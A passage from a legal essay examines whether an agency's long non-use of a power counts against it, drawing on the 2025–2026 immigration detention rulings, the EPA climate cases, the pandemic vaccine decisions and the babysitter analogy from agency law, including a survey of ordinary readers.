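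Her best evidence about Congress did not depend on the agency. The 1996 law also required detention of people with certain criminal records. Congress expected that requirement to affect about 45,000 people and was worried enough about detention space to let the government delay it for up to two years. It allowed no such delay for § 1225, although on the new reading that section would have required the detention of perhaps two million. Jones declined to speculate about the omission. But the omission is more informative than most congressional silences, because Congress had addressed a much smaller version of the same problem in the same law.

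In January 2025, Congress passed the Laken Riley Act, which required detention without bond for further groups, including unadmitted people accused of theft. Most of that requirement was unnecessary if the law already required detention of every unadmitted person. Jones answered that the act also removed the possibility of parole, a discretionary release for humanitarian reasons, and that the executive was not then enforcing § 1225 in full. Her second answer is plausible, but it implies that Congress knew of the practice and legislated with it in mind, much as it had with tobacco.

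In May 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed with the Fifth Circuit. In *Hernandez Alvarez v. Warden, Federal Detention Center Miami*, Judge Marcus (2026) granted that "applicant for admission" and "seeking admission" mean the same thing in everyday English. But Congress had defined "applicant for admission" to include people who never applied, so the comparison with a college applicant fails. "Seeking admission" has no such definition, and he thought it must either add a second condition or have no effect.

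That argument rested on text and structure, with history in support. Marcus was also skeptical of the government's reading, as *Utility Air* recommends when an agency claims an unheralded power, but he insisted that he was not applying the major questions doctrine. His skepticism was not entirely separate from the doctrine, because he faulted the reading for "falling well short of clear congressional authorization", which is the doctrine's test.

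The courts had evidence of what earlier officials believed, because government lawyers had told them. In a 2014 brief, the lawyers wrote that the ordinary meaning of "seeking admission" did not include people who had already entered the country and lived there continuously. In 2017, in *Jennings v. Rodriguez*, the Solicitor General told the justices that § 1226 was the provision for arrests within the United States and § 1225 the one for people who "arrive at our shores". Lawyers say what helps their client in the case at hand, and neither statement was a formal ruling. But the statements came under presidents of both parties, and the second came from an administration that had strong reasons to want a wider power to detain.

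Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Doubts Trump's Claim of Mandatory Detention Power* (2026) reported that Judge Joseph Bianco said at the Second Circuit argument in April 2026 that "no administration thought that power existed". Three weeks later, in his opinion for the court in *Cunha v. Freden* (2026), he rejected the Trump administration's detention policy as contrary to both the statute's language and decades of consistent practice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court rejects Trump migrant detention policy, creating national split* (2026).

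On July 30 the Seventh Circuit (2026) made the historical point more precisely, explaining that Congress had created a legal fiction that treats people inside the country as if they had never crossed the border, and that before 2025 no administration had suggested the fiction extended from removal procedures to detention. The same day, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government in *Rodriguez Vazquez v. Bostock*, with Judge Bress (2026) writing the opinion and one judge dissenting. The Sixth Circuit had also divided, with Judge Clay writing for two judges against the government and Judge Murphy writing a dissent longer than the majority opinion.

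By October, judges in nine of the eleven circuits to consider the mandatory detention policy had found it unlawful, and only the Fifth and Eighth had upheld it, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). The Fifth Circuit's ruling lost some of its practical effect in July, when the court held that detainees must get a hearing within 90 days (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

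The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on October 1, 2026, to review the Second Circuit's decision. The detainee, Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, is a Brazilian who entered the country about two decades ago, applied for asylum in 2016 and has no criminal record, his lawyers told the Associated Press. The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026) reports that the justices are likely to hear argument early in 2027 and rule by the end of June.

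### Early and consistent readings after *Loper Bright*

Under *Loper Bright*, the detainees can use the history as evidence of what the statute means, which is a better argument than an appeal to long habit. The Court ended deference to agencies, but it said that interpretations an agency issued around the time of enactment, and then kept to, "may be especially useful in determining the statute's meaning". The bond practice fits that description about as well as any practice could, since it began within months of the 1996 law and continued under five presidents.

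The 2025 reading has neither advantage. Before *Loper Bright*, courts might still have accepted it, because they regularly deferred to the Board of Immigration Appeals under *Chevron*. The government could have argued that the statute was ambiguous and the Board's view reasonable. Ambiguity no longer helps the government, which must now persuade judges that its reading is the best one. Since nearly thirty years of practice weigh against that reading, the government's safest course is to argue that the text is too clear for practice to matter.

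*Loper Bright* does not settle that argument. The Court called one kind of evidence "especially useful" but did not tell judges how much weight to give it or when clear wording makes it irrelevant, so Jones could accept the passage and still rule as she did.

### Who decides that a text is plain

Formally, each judge decides whether a text is clear, subject to correction by a higher court. No rule makes a text ambiguous just because competent judges disagree about it. When the Second Circuit ruled against the government, a Law & Crime headline described the ruling as *Dictated by the plain text*, almost the same terms the Fifth Circuit had used in ruling for the government.

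Judges also differ over how sure they must be before they call a text clear. Two years before he joined the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Fixing Statutory Interpretation* (2016) that he probably called a text clear when the balance favored one reading by about 65 to 35, while a few of his colleagues wanted something nearer to 90 to 10. He thought there was no objective way to choose between these thresholds.

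Suppose two judges agree that the words alone make the government's reading of the detention law 70 percent likely, and that the long bond practice has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. The first judge calls a text plain at 65 percent, and so ignores the practice and rules for the government. The second requires 90 percent, and so considers the practice, which lowers the probability to about 41 percent, and rules for the detainee. Their rulings differ only because they set different thresholds for ignoring the practice. A judge who weighed text and practice together from the start would not need such a threshold, and would still follow a text as clear as the one in *Thompson*.

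The votes of other judges are some evidence of whether a text is plain. Vladeck, a law professor and sharp critic of the policy, reports counts by Politico in *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*. By August 2026, 469 district judges had rejected the government's reading and about 54 had accepted it. Roughly three-quarters of the 54 were Trump appointees, but most Trump appointees who ruled on such cases had rejected the government's reading.

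The number of rulings is less informative than the number of judges. By mid-November, at least 22,150 of some 26,600 rulings had gone against the government, but one judge in Georgia had issued 430 of them by August, and trial judges must follow the circuit court above them. Vladeck's January figures are better evidence because no appeals court had yet issued a full decision. By then, 308 judges had rejected the government's reading and 14 had accepted it.

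A count this lopsided makes it hard to believe that the text plainly favors the government. It is weaker evidence that the text plainly favors the detainees, because these judges read one another's opinions and had all worked for years in a system that gave such people bond hearings. The old practice may have influenced which reading seemed plain to them.

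## New problems as a reason for new uses of old text

People were entering the country without inspection long before 1996, so immigration officials had constant occasions to use the detention power the government now claims. In many other disputes, the problem arose, or scientists recognized it, decades after Congress wrote the statute. Critics of the inference from non-use have a stronger argument in those disputes, because an agency can hardly use a power against a problem that nobody has noticed. Some also argue that novelty is a poor guide to a statute's meaning in general.

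### General words and unforeseen problems

In 1999 a group of private organizations asked EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to set such limits and that it would not set them even if the Act did. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against EPA 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

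Section 202(a) of the Act requires EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. The Act defines an air pollutant broadly enough to cover almost any substance that enters the outdoor air. Stevens, writing for the majority, conceded that the legislators of 1970 and 1977 might not have known that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he thought they knew science would change and chose broad words to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. If he was right, their ignorance of climate change does not count against EPA's power.

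EPA had modeled its refusal on the tobacco case, but its record was very different from the FDA's. It had never denied having this power before 2003, and in 1998 it had claimed it. Congress therefore had no settled disclaimer to rely on when it passed later laws.

Deacon and Litman (2023), in *The New Major Questions Doctrine*, argue that the doctrine treats the usual reasons for delegation as objections to it. Congress delegates partly because agencies know more than legislators and can respond faster to events. A court that demands clear words for every large measure expects legislators to predict both the problem and the remedy. Listing more remedies may not help, because courts sometimes treat a list as complete, or limit an agency to measures like those listed, as the majority did in the eviction case.

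Jody Freeman and David Spence made a more practical case in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014). They studied how EPA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adapt old laws when a divided Congress fails to update them, and concluded that agencies are better suited to this work than courts. Their argument gives courts a reason to tolerate new readings, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress originally granted, because a deadlock in 2014 has little bearing on the meaning of words enacted in 1970.

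Gorsuch replied in his *West Virginia* concurrence that an agency's use of an old statute aimed at one problem to solve "a new and different problem" can be a warning sign. He accepted that old statutes sometimes cover situations Congress never imagined. He was concerned about a change of subject, as when a law about dangers at work is used to fight a disease that people can catch anywhere.

General words also do not always show that legislators were planning for the unknown. Leske (2026), a critic of the doctrine, describes an example, the *Benzene Case* of 1980, in *More Major Questions Hypocrisy*. OSHA had limited workers' exposure to benzene, which causes cancer, as strictly as industry could technically and economically manage. The plurality required the agency to show a significant risk first, because otherwise it would have "unprecedented power over American industry". Rehnquist, concurring,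 thought that Congress had used vague language to avoid a choice too divisive to settle. If he was right, the broad wording reflected a failure to agree, and OSHA could not treat it as a decision to grant the power.

*Massachusetts* is easier to defend against Gorsuch's objection than most later cases. Carbon dioxide was a new concern, but EPA had regulated pollution from cars for decades, and the remedy, an emission standard, was familiar. *West Virginia* involved a new remedy for the same problem. A statute that covers "any" pollutant plainly allows new pollutants to be added. It is less obvious that a statute allows new remedies when the general word describes what the agency may do, as "system" did in *West Virginia*.

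### The first use of any power

Every power is new the first time an agency uses it, so a rule against new powers would leave agencies with none. Litman (2017) made a similar argument about Congress in *Debunking Antinovelty*. She argued that courts should stop treating a federal statute's novelty as a sign that it violates federalism or the separation of powers.

Her history of the idea begins with *New York v. United States* (1992), in which the Supreme Court remarked in passing that a provision requiring states to legislate appeared to be unique. Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, Scalia turned the remark into an argument, writing that if earlier Congresses had avoided a "highly attractive power", there was reason to believe that they thought they lacked it. This is very close to Frankfurter's reasoning about alert officials at the FTC.

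A stronger version appeared in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had created a board to supervise accounting firms and made its members unusually hard to remove. Roberts called the "lack of historical precedent" for such a body the "most telling indication" of a severe constitutional problem. He took the phrase from a dissent Kavanaugh had written as an appeals court judge. Roberts used it again in 2012 in the case about the duty to buy health insurance.

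The phrase moved from constitutional law to agency power in January 2022, when the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule. The majority wrote that the lack of precedent, together with the breadth of the authority claimed, was a "telling indication" that the agency had gone beyond its legitimate reach. *Free Enterprise Fund* was about whether Congress could create such a board at all. The OSHA case was about what Congress had authorized in a 1970 statute, and an agency's failure to act earlier might bear on that question quite differently.

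Litman objects to the constitutional version mainly because Congress does not reliably use all its powers. Passing a law is difficult, and legislators respond to the conditions of their own time. Deacon and Litman apply the same objection to agencies. For example, a court may close off one method of regulation but leave another open, or another agency's new rule may force a change of approach. Markets, scientific knowledge and official priorities also change.

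They also point out that an agency must show a rational connection between its rules and the facts it has found. In 1985, OSHA could not lawfully have ordered vaccination against a pandemic, because there was no pandemic to justify the order. When a power depends on an event, the law often rules out the earlier uses that would have made the power look familiar. Non-use before the event is therefore about equally likely whether or not the agency has the power, so it is little evidence either way.

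However, the courts' inference from long non-use may be stronger for agencies than for Congress, provided that the agency had occasions to act. Deacon and Litman concede that agencies face fewer obstacles than Congress does. If the difficulty of acting best explains inaction, an agency's inaction is harder to explain. Agency officials also work with a few statutes every day, while legislators must choose among thousands of subjects.

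The argument that every power has a first use is correct, but no court has openly adopted a rule against first uses. The justices have approved some, including EPA's greenhouse gas limits for plants that needed permits anyway. The argument is more effective against the OSHA opinion, in which the justices counted fifty years without a comparable rule but did not ask how often the agency had faced a comparable disease.

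Defenders of the doctrine are also wary of changed circumstances as an explanation, because officials may use an emergency as an excuse. Chen and Estreicher, in *The New Nondelegation*, observe that gridlock and national emergencies have led presidents of both parties to seek unprecedented change through agencies. They argue that an agency should not achieve by regulation what Congress has failed to pass. Gorsuch made a related point in the OSHA case, writing that declarations of emergency would never end if courts relaxed the limits on executive power during emergencies.

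The eviction moratorium is probably their best example. As Adler recounts, the CDC first imposed it in September 2020. In the summer of 2021 five justices appeared ready to hold it unlawful, and it survived only because it was about to expire. After Congress refused to extend it, the agency imposed it again with superficial changes.

Deacon and Litman reply that courts already have a more precise way to deal with false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed that officials did not believe the reason they gave for it. A general suspicion of new measures would also count against officials who were sincere. This reply answers the charge of pretext well, but it does not address what seems the more common danger, an official who sincerely believes in an emergency and overestimates what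 the law allows. A court can still deal with that official by examining how closely the measure fits the statute, without considering how long it went untried.

### Early claims and patient agencies

If disuse counts against a power, an agency has a reason to use every power it arguably has soon after Congress passes the statute. Deacon and Litman say the doctrine makes grants of authority "use it or lose it". They add that nobody knows how many times an agency must use a power to keep it, or how soon.

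Suppose an agency sees a 20 percent chance that it will need a power thirty years from now, and that disuse would by then reduce its chance of winning in court from 70 percent to 40 percent. The chance that it will both need the power and win in court is 14 percent if it uses the power early and 8 percent if it doesn't. If a minor early rule has few drawbacks, officials therefore have an incentive to issue one even though they have no present use for it.

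Officials probably respond only weakly to this incentive. They seldom stay for thirty years, and an early rule must rest on facts and may provoke a lawsuit at once. A written claim of authority is an easier precaution. EPA's 1998 statement took almost no effort, and it helped defeat the agency's later claim that it lacked the power. If every agency published such statements as a precaution, the statements would no longer show what officials believed, and courts would have to ignore them.

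A more realistic worry is that agencies will be punished for restraint. The government told the justices that OSHA had ordered vaccination or testing only after concluding that employers' own measures were not controlling the virus. Most people would want an agency to try milder measures first, but doing so lengthens the record of non-use. Candor can also hurt an agency's case, as when the FTC's 1935 request for clearer authority became an argument against it in *Bunte Brothers*. An agency that hid its doubts would have left no such evidence.

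The doctrine affects agencies already working under old statutes differently. They cannot go back and use a power earlier, so they try to make a new rule look less new. Hornung (2020), in *Agency Lawyers' Answers to the Major Questions Doctrine*, studied the Clean Power Plan, which EPA proposed in 2014 and completed in 2015. He argues that the major questions doctrine pushed the agency's lawyers toward a narrower reading of the Clean Air Act, which could have meant smaller cuts in emissions, even though their first reading was well supported under the law of the time. The narrower version still lost in *West Virginia*. Hornung admits that it is hard to separate the doctrine's influence from the ordinary fear of losing a lawsuit, and most of his evidence comes from one rule.

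Defenders can answer that an agency's inaction also affects the people it regulates. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), the Department of Labor claimed that drug companies owed their sales representatives overtime pay. The companies had treated them as exempt for decades, and the department had never objected. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the new view, partly because the department's long and conspicuous inaction made unfair surprise more likely. The Court also thought the department had most likely failed to act because it considered the practice lawful.

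Only the second of those reasons is evidence about the statute. Lack of notice is a strong objection to holding a company liable for what it did before the agency changed its position, but a weaker objection to a rule that takes effect after public comment and applies only to future conduct. A factory owner may still lose money on an investment made under the old rules, but a long transition period would reduce that loss without taking away any power Congress gave the agency.

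### Deregulation and the difficulty of amending statutes

Deacon and Litman argue that the doctrine consistently favors less regulation and older policies. Congress wrote most of the important regulatory statutes before the courts required it to authorize major measures explicitly. An agency limited to its early methods would also have trouble with later problems. In their hypothetical, EPA begins by regulating visible pollution that quickly makes people ill, and must then use the same methods against sources and pollutants that scientists discover much later.

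They see another bias in how the justices consider policies that an agency has not adopted. In the eviction case, the majority asked whether the CDC's reading would also let it order free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working at home. Such questions are a fair way to test a broad theory, but they make the doctrine easier to trigger, because an opponent can object to hypothetical rules as well as the real one.

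The usual reply is that Congress can amend the statute. It did so for tobacco in 2009, but that took nine years. Deacon and Litman consider this option mostly hypothetical, because a bill must pass both houses and usually needs a supermajority in the Senate. They add that the Senate's makeup favors Republicans, so Democrats depend more on agencies to carry out their policies.

The difficulty of legislating is also an argument for the doctrine. Whether a court wrongly denies a power or wrongly upholds one, the mistake is hard to correct because it takes a new law. Wrongly upholding a power is often harder to correct while the president who claimed it is in office, because the president can veto a law removing it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. This supports care about large transfers of power to the executive, but it applies equally to a power claimed in a statute's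 first year, so it is not a reason to treat disuse as evidence against a power.

Deacon and Litman also accuse the justices of applying the doctrine selectively. They contrast the pandemic cases with *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), in which broad language let the Trump administration exempt employers from covering contraception. The comparison gives their accusation some support, but that decision came before the Court strengthened the doctrine in 2021 and 2022. Roberts later applied the doctrine to a Republican president's tariffs, though without a majority.

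It is easier to show that the doctrine favors deregulation than that it favors one party. Because agencies must prove their power, the doctrine burdens rules that impose duties more than rules that remove them. Hornung found that EPA's lawyers took much less care over the doctrine when they repealed the Clean Power Plan than when they wrote the plan. Adler would accept much of this imbalance because he puts the burden of proof on the agency, but that doesn't explain why the burden should grow as a statute ages.

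### Two vaccine rules on one day

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on two COVID-19 vaccine requirements. It blocked OSHA's rule for large employers and upheld a Department of Health and Human Services rule in *Biden v. Missouri*. The second rule required hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities to have their staff vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions, to keep receiving money from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs.

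The majority in *Missouri* conceded that the rule went further than the department's earlier measures against infection, but explained that the secretary of health had never faced an infection problem of this scale. That explanation applied just as well to OSHA, which had not faced a comparable pandemic since Congress created it. Yet the majority in the OSHA case treated the lack of earlier rules as evidence against the agency's power.

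The facts only partly distinguish the two cases. Both involved the same virus and vaccines, but OSHA's rule covered about eight times as many people and applied across most of the economy. The health department's rule protected patients, many of them old or already ill, from the people treating them. Health workers were also used to vaccination requirements for diseases such as hepatitis B and measles, although these usually came from employers and states. The health department's rule was therefore a smaller step from existing practice, even if no federal health secretary had issued one like it before.

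The statutory text is the weakest basis for distinguishing the two vaccine cases, and it arguably supports the opposite results. OSHA's statute allows emergency standards against grave dangers to workers, including "new hazards". The health department relied on general authority to make rules necessary for running its programs, and on provisions about patients' health and safety. Deacon and Litman point out that some of the covered facilities were not subject to any express health and safety provision, so the majority had to read one in from elsewhere. The health statutes also gave specific examples of permitted requirements, but the majority did not use them to narrow the general words as it had in the eviction case. Mila Sohoni, a law professor whom they quote, thought a purely textual approach would have reversed both vaccine results.

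The agencies' missions explain the outcomes best. The majority thought that the health secretary's job plainly included controlling infection in the facilities his department pays for. It thought OSHA's job was to protect people from the dangers of work, and a virus that also spreads at home, at school and at sporting events did not seem to be that kind of danger. The distinction is reasonable but not decisive, because COVID-19 was also a danger at work, where employees share indoor air for hours and cannot easily choose who is around them. OSHA could have made a better case for a rule limited to crowded workplaces, and the majority said that the agency could regulate particular jobs where the risk was unusual.

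The form of the two rules mattered too. A hospital could in theory avoid its rule by refusing the government's money, while an employer could not opt out of OSHA's. But few hospitals can survive without Medicare, so the difference was smaller in practice.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted both to block the first rule and to uphold the second. Three justices would have allowed both, and four would have allowed neither, so most of the Court did not think the differences between the cases were enough to change the result. Since neither agency had faced such a pandemic, the lack of earlier rules like these should have been almost no evidence against either agency's power. The majority in the OSHA case could have relied on the breadth of the rule and the agency's limited mission without mentioning that OSHA had issued no such rule in the previous half century.

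### A power that EPA used and then disowned

In February 2026 EPA denied having a power that it had used for more than fifteen years. In 2009, after *Massachusetts*, it issued an "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and that new vehicles add to those gases. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* withdrew that finding and repealed all the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA now says that section 202(a), on its best reading, does not authorize those standards.

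According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, EPA relied entirely on its legal interpretation, "corroborated by the major questions doctrine", and considered it unnecessary to resolve the scientific questions. The agency did not claim that the science had changed. Davis Polk's *EPA's Endangerment Finding* says that EPA reinterpreted the words "air pollution". EPA left its greenhouse gas rules for power plants and aircraft engines in place, although the same reasoning might apply to them.

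Past non-use gives little support to EPA's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding. EPA did not set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles under section 202(a) until 2010, but for much of the time before then there was no scientific consensus to justify them. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that three successive administrations then based vehicle standards on the finding. The power may be large, but because of that use it was no longer unheralded in 2026.

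The long use does not prove that the power exists, either, because use cannot create an ungranted power, as Jackson remarked in *Morton Salt*. A critic who discounts decades of non-use should also be cautious about relying on sixteen years of use. The 2007 decision is a better argument against the repeal, since Stevens found the statute unambiguous and held that EPA could regulate these gases from new vehicles. WHIO's *Health and environmental groups sue EPA over endangerment finding repeal* (2026) reported that the groups challenging the repeal accuse the administration of "rehashing legal arguments" that the Supreme Court rejected in that case.

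EPA's reply depends partly on the difference between "air pollutant", which the 2007 decision interpreted at length, and "air pollution", which it discussed less. Scalia argued in dissent that air pollution meant impurities in the air near the ground, not changes high in the atmosphere. The distinction exists in the text, but it is hard to reconcile with the majority's broader holding that EPA had authority over these emissions. None of the five justices in that majority is still on the Court, so the decision may be less secure than its wording suggests.

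The 2026 disclaimer adds very little evidence of its own, because the officials who made it had a reason to disclaim the power. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, called the finding "the Holy Grail of federal regulatory overreach", according to The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*. A later administration could have restored the standards if EPA had repealed them only because it thought them unwise, but if the courts agree that the power never existed, only Congress can grant it. An administration that wanted the standards gone for good would therefore prefer to deny the power, whatever it privately thought of the law.

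Suppose such an administration would deny the power 80 percent of the time if it existed and 90 percent of the time if it did not. A judge who began 70 percent sure that Congress had granted the power would still be about 67 percent sure after hearing the denial. The FDA's statements of 1964 and 1965 deserved more weight because they did not come from officials trying to undo a program of their own.

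*Loper Bright* gives EPA no more help on this point, because the 2026 reading came more than fifty years after the 1970 amendments and contradicts the position of three administrations. The 2009 reading was also late, so neither side can rely on early agency practice. A court therefore has to decide mainly from the text and *Massachusetts*.

Congress's later actions are also inconclusive. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes that Congress has paid for climate research since the late 1970s but has not directed agencies to issue rules that reduce greenhouse gases. Congress may have thought a separate direction unnecessary, since section 202(a) already requires standards once EPA makes an endangerment finding. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress described carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases as air pollutants when it created new grant programs under the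 Clean Air Act. That description is consistent with the 2007 decision but is far from ratifying the vehicle standards.

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and a coalition that includes 24 states brought its own case a month later. A group of young people who are also suing asked the court to suspend the repeal, and a panel refused on October 5, 2026 (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The refusal leaves the repeal in force during the litigation and does not decide whether EPA has the power.

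## How human agents are expected to read old instructions

Judges who doubt a new claim of agency power sometimes compare the agency with a person carrying out someone else's instructions. Lawyers call the person who gives the authority the principal and the person who acts under it the agent. The best-known comparison is in Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court's student loan case. A parent leaves her young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days of rides and a night in a hotel.

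Barrett thought the trip might fit the instruction literally, but probably not as a reasonable person would understand it, because a parent willing to allow such a big outing would have said so more clearly. Her answer could change if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, shown the babysitter where to find the suitcases, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. It could also change for reasons that don't depend on anything the parent said, such as the babysitter being the children's grandparent or having taken them on such trips before.

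Earlier trips would make it more likely that the babysitter had permission for this one, but it does not follow that their absence counts against her. Barrett's doubts came from the size of the outing, and she would have the same doubts if the babysitter had never worked for the family before.

### Common sense or a rule about delegation

Gorsuch challenged the example in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case. He argued that children do have fun on rollercoasters and in hotels, so the ordinary meaning of the words covers the trip. He contrasted this with an old example that Barrett had also used, a law that punishes anyone who "drew blood in the streets". Nobody would apply that law to a surgeon treating a patient, because "drew blood" means one thing in medicine and another in a fight, whereas "fun" has no second meaning that excludes amusement parks.

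In Gorsuch's view, the babysitter is wrong to take the children on the trip because she is using the parents' authority, and an agent needs clear permission to do something extraordinary. To show this, he kept the instruction the same and changed the relationship. If one parent left the children with the other, the trip might well be fine. In a community that raises children collectively, such as a kibbutz, he thought the answer was not obvious. He concluded that the limit comes from a norm about delegated power, which is so familiar that many Americans mistake it for common sense.

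Barrett answered that she had never claimed that common sense alone explains the Court's major questions cases. She said a reader also considers background legal conventions and the Constitution's structure. She accepted that the old agency and corporate cases Gorsuch had collected were evidence of such a convention, but she thought it helped a reader find the most natural meaning of a text and did not entitle a judge to choose a worse reading. She suggested that she and Gorsuch might disagree only about how much clarity is necessary. She understood him to mean that Congress must always speak precisely when it gives away a major power, whereas she would accept less obvious clues.

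Gorsuch's comparison with the other parent shows that the relationship matters, but Barrett can easily accept that because her own grandparent example shows the same thing. The justices differ more over cases like the suitcases. The parent's gesture suggests that an overnight trip is acceptable, but she has not said so. Barrett could let the babysitter rely on the gesture. A strict demand for clear words is meant to protect the parent's authority, but it would rule out the trip even if she had meant to allow it.

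### What ordinary people thought

Gorsuch also complained that Barrett had offered no evidence of what people expect when Congress delegates power. Two years earlier, *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum 2024) had at least tested her babysitter example on ordinary Americans. The researchers recruited 500 U.S. residents through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analyzed answers from the 475 who passed attention and comprehension checks. In their version, the parent says, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend."

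Each participant read one of five endings to the story and decided whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the babysitter's response was. The researchers later repeated the experiment and obtained usable data from 445 participants.

| What the babysitter did | Violated the instruction (first survey) | Violated the instruction (repeat) | Average reasonableness (first survey) |
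|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a movie to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games with them and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |
| Spent money only on a movie for the babysitter | 85% | 81% | 3.32 |

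The amusement park result is evidence against Barrett's claim about ordinary readers, since 92 percent thought the babysitter who went there had followed the instruction. But 90 percent said the same of the babysitter in the alligator example, although they rated that response unreasonable. Many people evidently think an agent can stay within the words of an instruction and still do something the principal would not have wanted. Asking whether the babysitter followed the instruction may therefore be a poor way to measure what the parent authorized.

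In the repeat survey, researchers asked directly whether the instruction authorized the amusement park trip, as Ilan Wurman, a law professor who defends the doctrine, had suggested. 85 percent said it did, which is probably the best evidence against Barrett. But when they asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip, only 57 percent said yes. This second question is closer to Barrett's claim, which is about a reasonable reader, and the answers suggest that people are divided.

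The survey's wording may have made the trip seem more acceptable. In Barrett's example, the parent hands over a credit card and talks about fun, while the parent in the survey tells the babysitter to use the card. That difference could also explain why almost half of the first group thought an afternoon of card games, which cost nothing, violated the instruction. In all five endings the children had fun, so participants knew that the babysitter had achieved the stated goal.

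Josh Blackman, another law professor, objected on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that parents usually give babysitters fairly specific instructions. He thought a regular nanny might have more freedom but would still need express permission for a road trip with a hotel stay. In the repeat survey, only 7 percent of parents said the trip violated the instruction. That figure comes from about 34 parents, because 38 percent of the participants had children and only a fifth of those parents would have read about the trip. The group is too small for a precise estimate, but large enough to make it unlikely that most parents share Blackman's view.

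Tobia and colleagues also tested a related argument for the doctrine, that a text becomes less clear as more depends on it. Participants read about Bob, who says he knows his bank will be open on Saturday. In one version little depends on his deposit, and in the other an important check will bounce if he is wrong. When little was at stake, 95 percent accepted that Bob knew, compared with 86 percent when the check was at risk. Participants then read one of four statements about the bank's hours, some clear and some vague. The stakes had no detectable effect on whether they found the statement clear. Bob may still have a good reason to call the bank when a mistake would be expensive, even if the statement is just as clear.

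None of the stories varied what the babysitter had done on earlier weekends or involved a standing instruction, meaning one that governs many later occasions. The results are therefore evidence about how people judge large or unusual acts, but not about whether people would read an instruction more narrowly after years in which nobody had used it for such an act.

### Actual and implied authority

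The law of agency has rules for what an agent may do under a general instruction. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Agency 3d*, Barrett quoted one of them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the institute's summary of American agency law. The Restatement's central idea is actual authority. An agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, based on what the principal has communicated to her by words or conduct.

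An agent's sincere belief that she has authority is not enough if a reasonable person in her position would not share it. She also cannot create authority by deciding what would be good for the principal. A babysitter who thinks the children badly need a holiday still needs some sign that their parent wants her to take them on one.

The agent also has authority for acts that the instruction implies or that are needed to carry it out, which lawyers often call implied authority. If a parent tells the babysitter to use the credit card to take the children to a movie, she may pay for parking too, although nobody mentioned it. She must interpret the instruction in light of everything she knows about the parent. If she knows the parent always uses "fun" to mean an afternoon outdoors, she must take that private meaning into account.

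The meaning of an old instruction can change over time, because the test is what the agent believes when she acts. Suppose an owner told a property manager in 2015 to "keep the house rented". If the manager learns in 2025 that the owner plans to move back in next month, she can no longer reasonably believe that the owner wants a new one-year lease. A court reading a statute from 1970, by contrast, normally asks what Congress granted in 1970, and a later change in what legislators want has no effect until they enact it.

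Nineteenth-century courts often read private grants of authority strictly, especially powers of attorney, the documents that let one person act for another. Gorsuch relied on these cases in the Supreme Court. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), an English court held that an agent authorized to act in all the principal's affairs could not accept certain debts on his behalf, because the document did not expressly allow it. In *Palmer v. Hatch* (1870), an agent with power to sell whiskey could not promise buyers that nobody would later seize the casks, because such a promise was "unusual and extraordinary". In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), a mine manager could not borrow money on the owner's credit, even in an emergency.

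Gorsuch explained that these courts were trying to protect principals, who write broad instructions because they cannot foresee everything. An agent can exploit the loose wording for his own benefit. But the whiskey and mine cases depended on whether the act was unusual for that kind of business, and in Gorsuch's account neither court considered how long the agent had gone without doing it. The mine manager would have needed express permission to borrow no matter how long he had held the job.

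A strict rule also disadvantages principals. Someone who gives a broad instruction often wants an agent who can deal with unexpected situations, and an agent who waits for express permission may do too little. Many survey participants seem to have thought the babysitter who spent nothing did too little. The reasonable belief test works better here because it lets the agent consider the cost and risk of an act without requiring the principal to list every permitted act in advance.

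### Past dealings

Barrett's opinion, as Tobia and colleagues quote it, lists the "prior dealings" of principal and agent as part of the context for an instruction, along with the customs of their trade and the principal's business and personal situation. Such facts can limit an instruction, as in her other example, where a grocer sends a clerk to an orchard to buy apples. If the shop usually keeps 200 apples on hand, Barrett wrote in a passage quoted by the broadcaster KRDO, the clerk has no actual authority to buy 1,000. The clerk can infer from the usual stock how many apples the grocer can probably sell before they rot.

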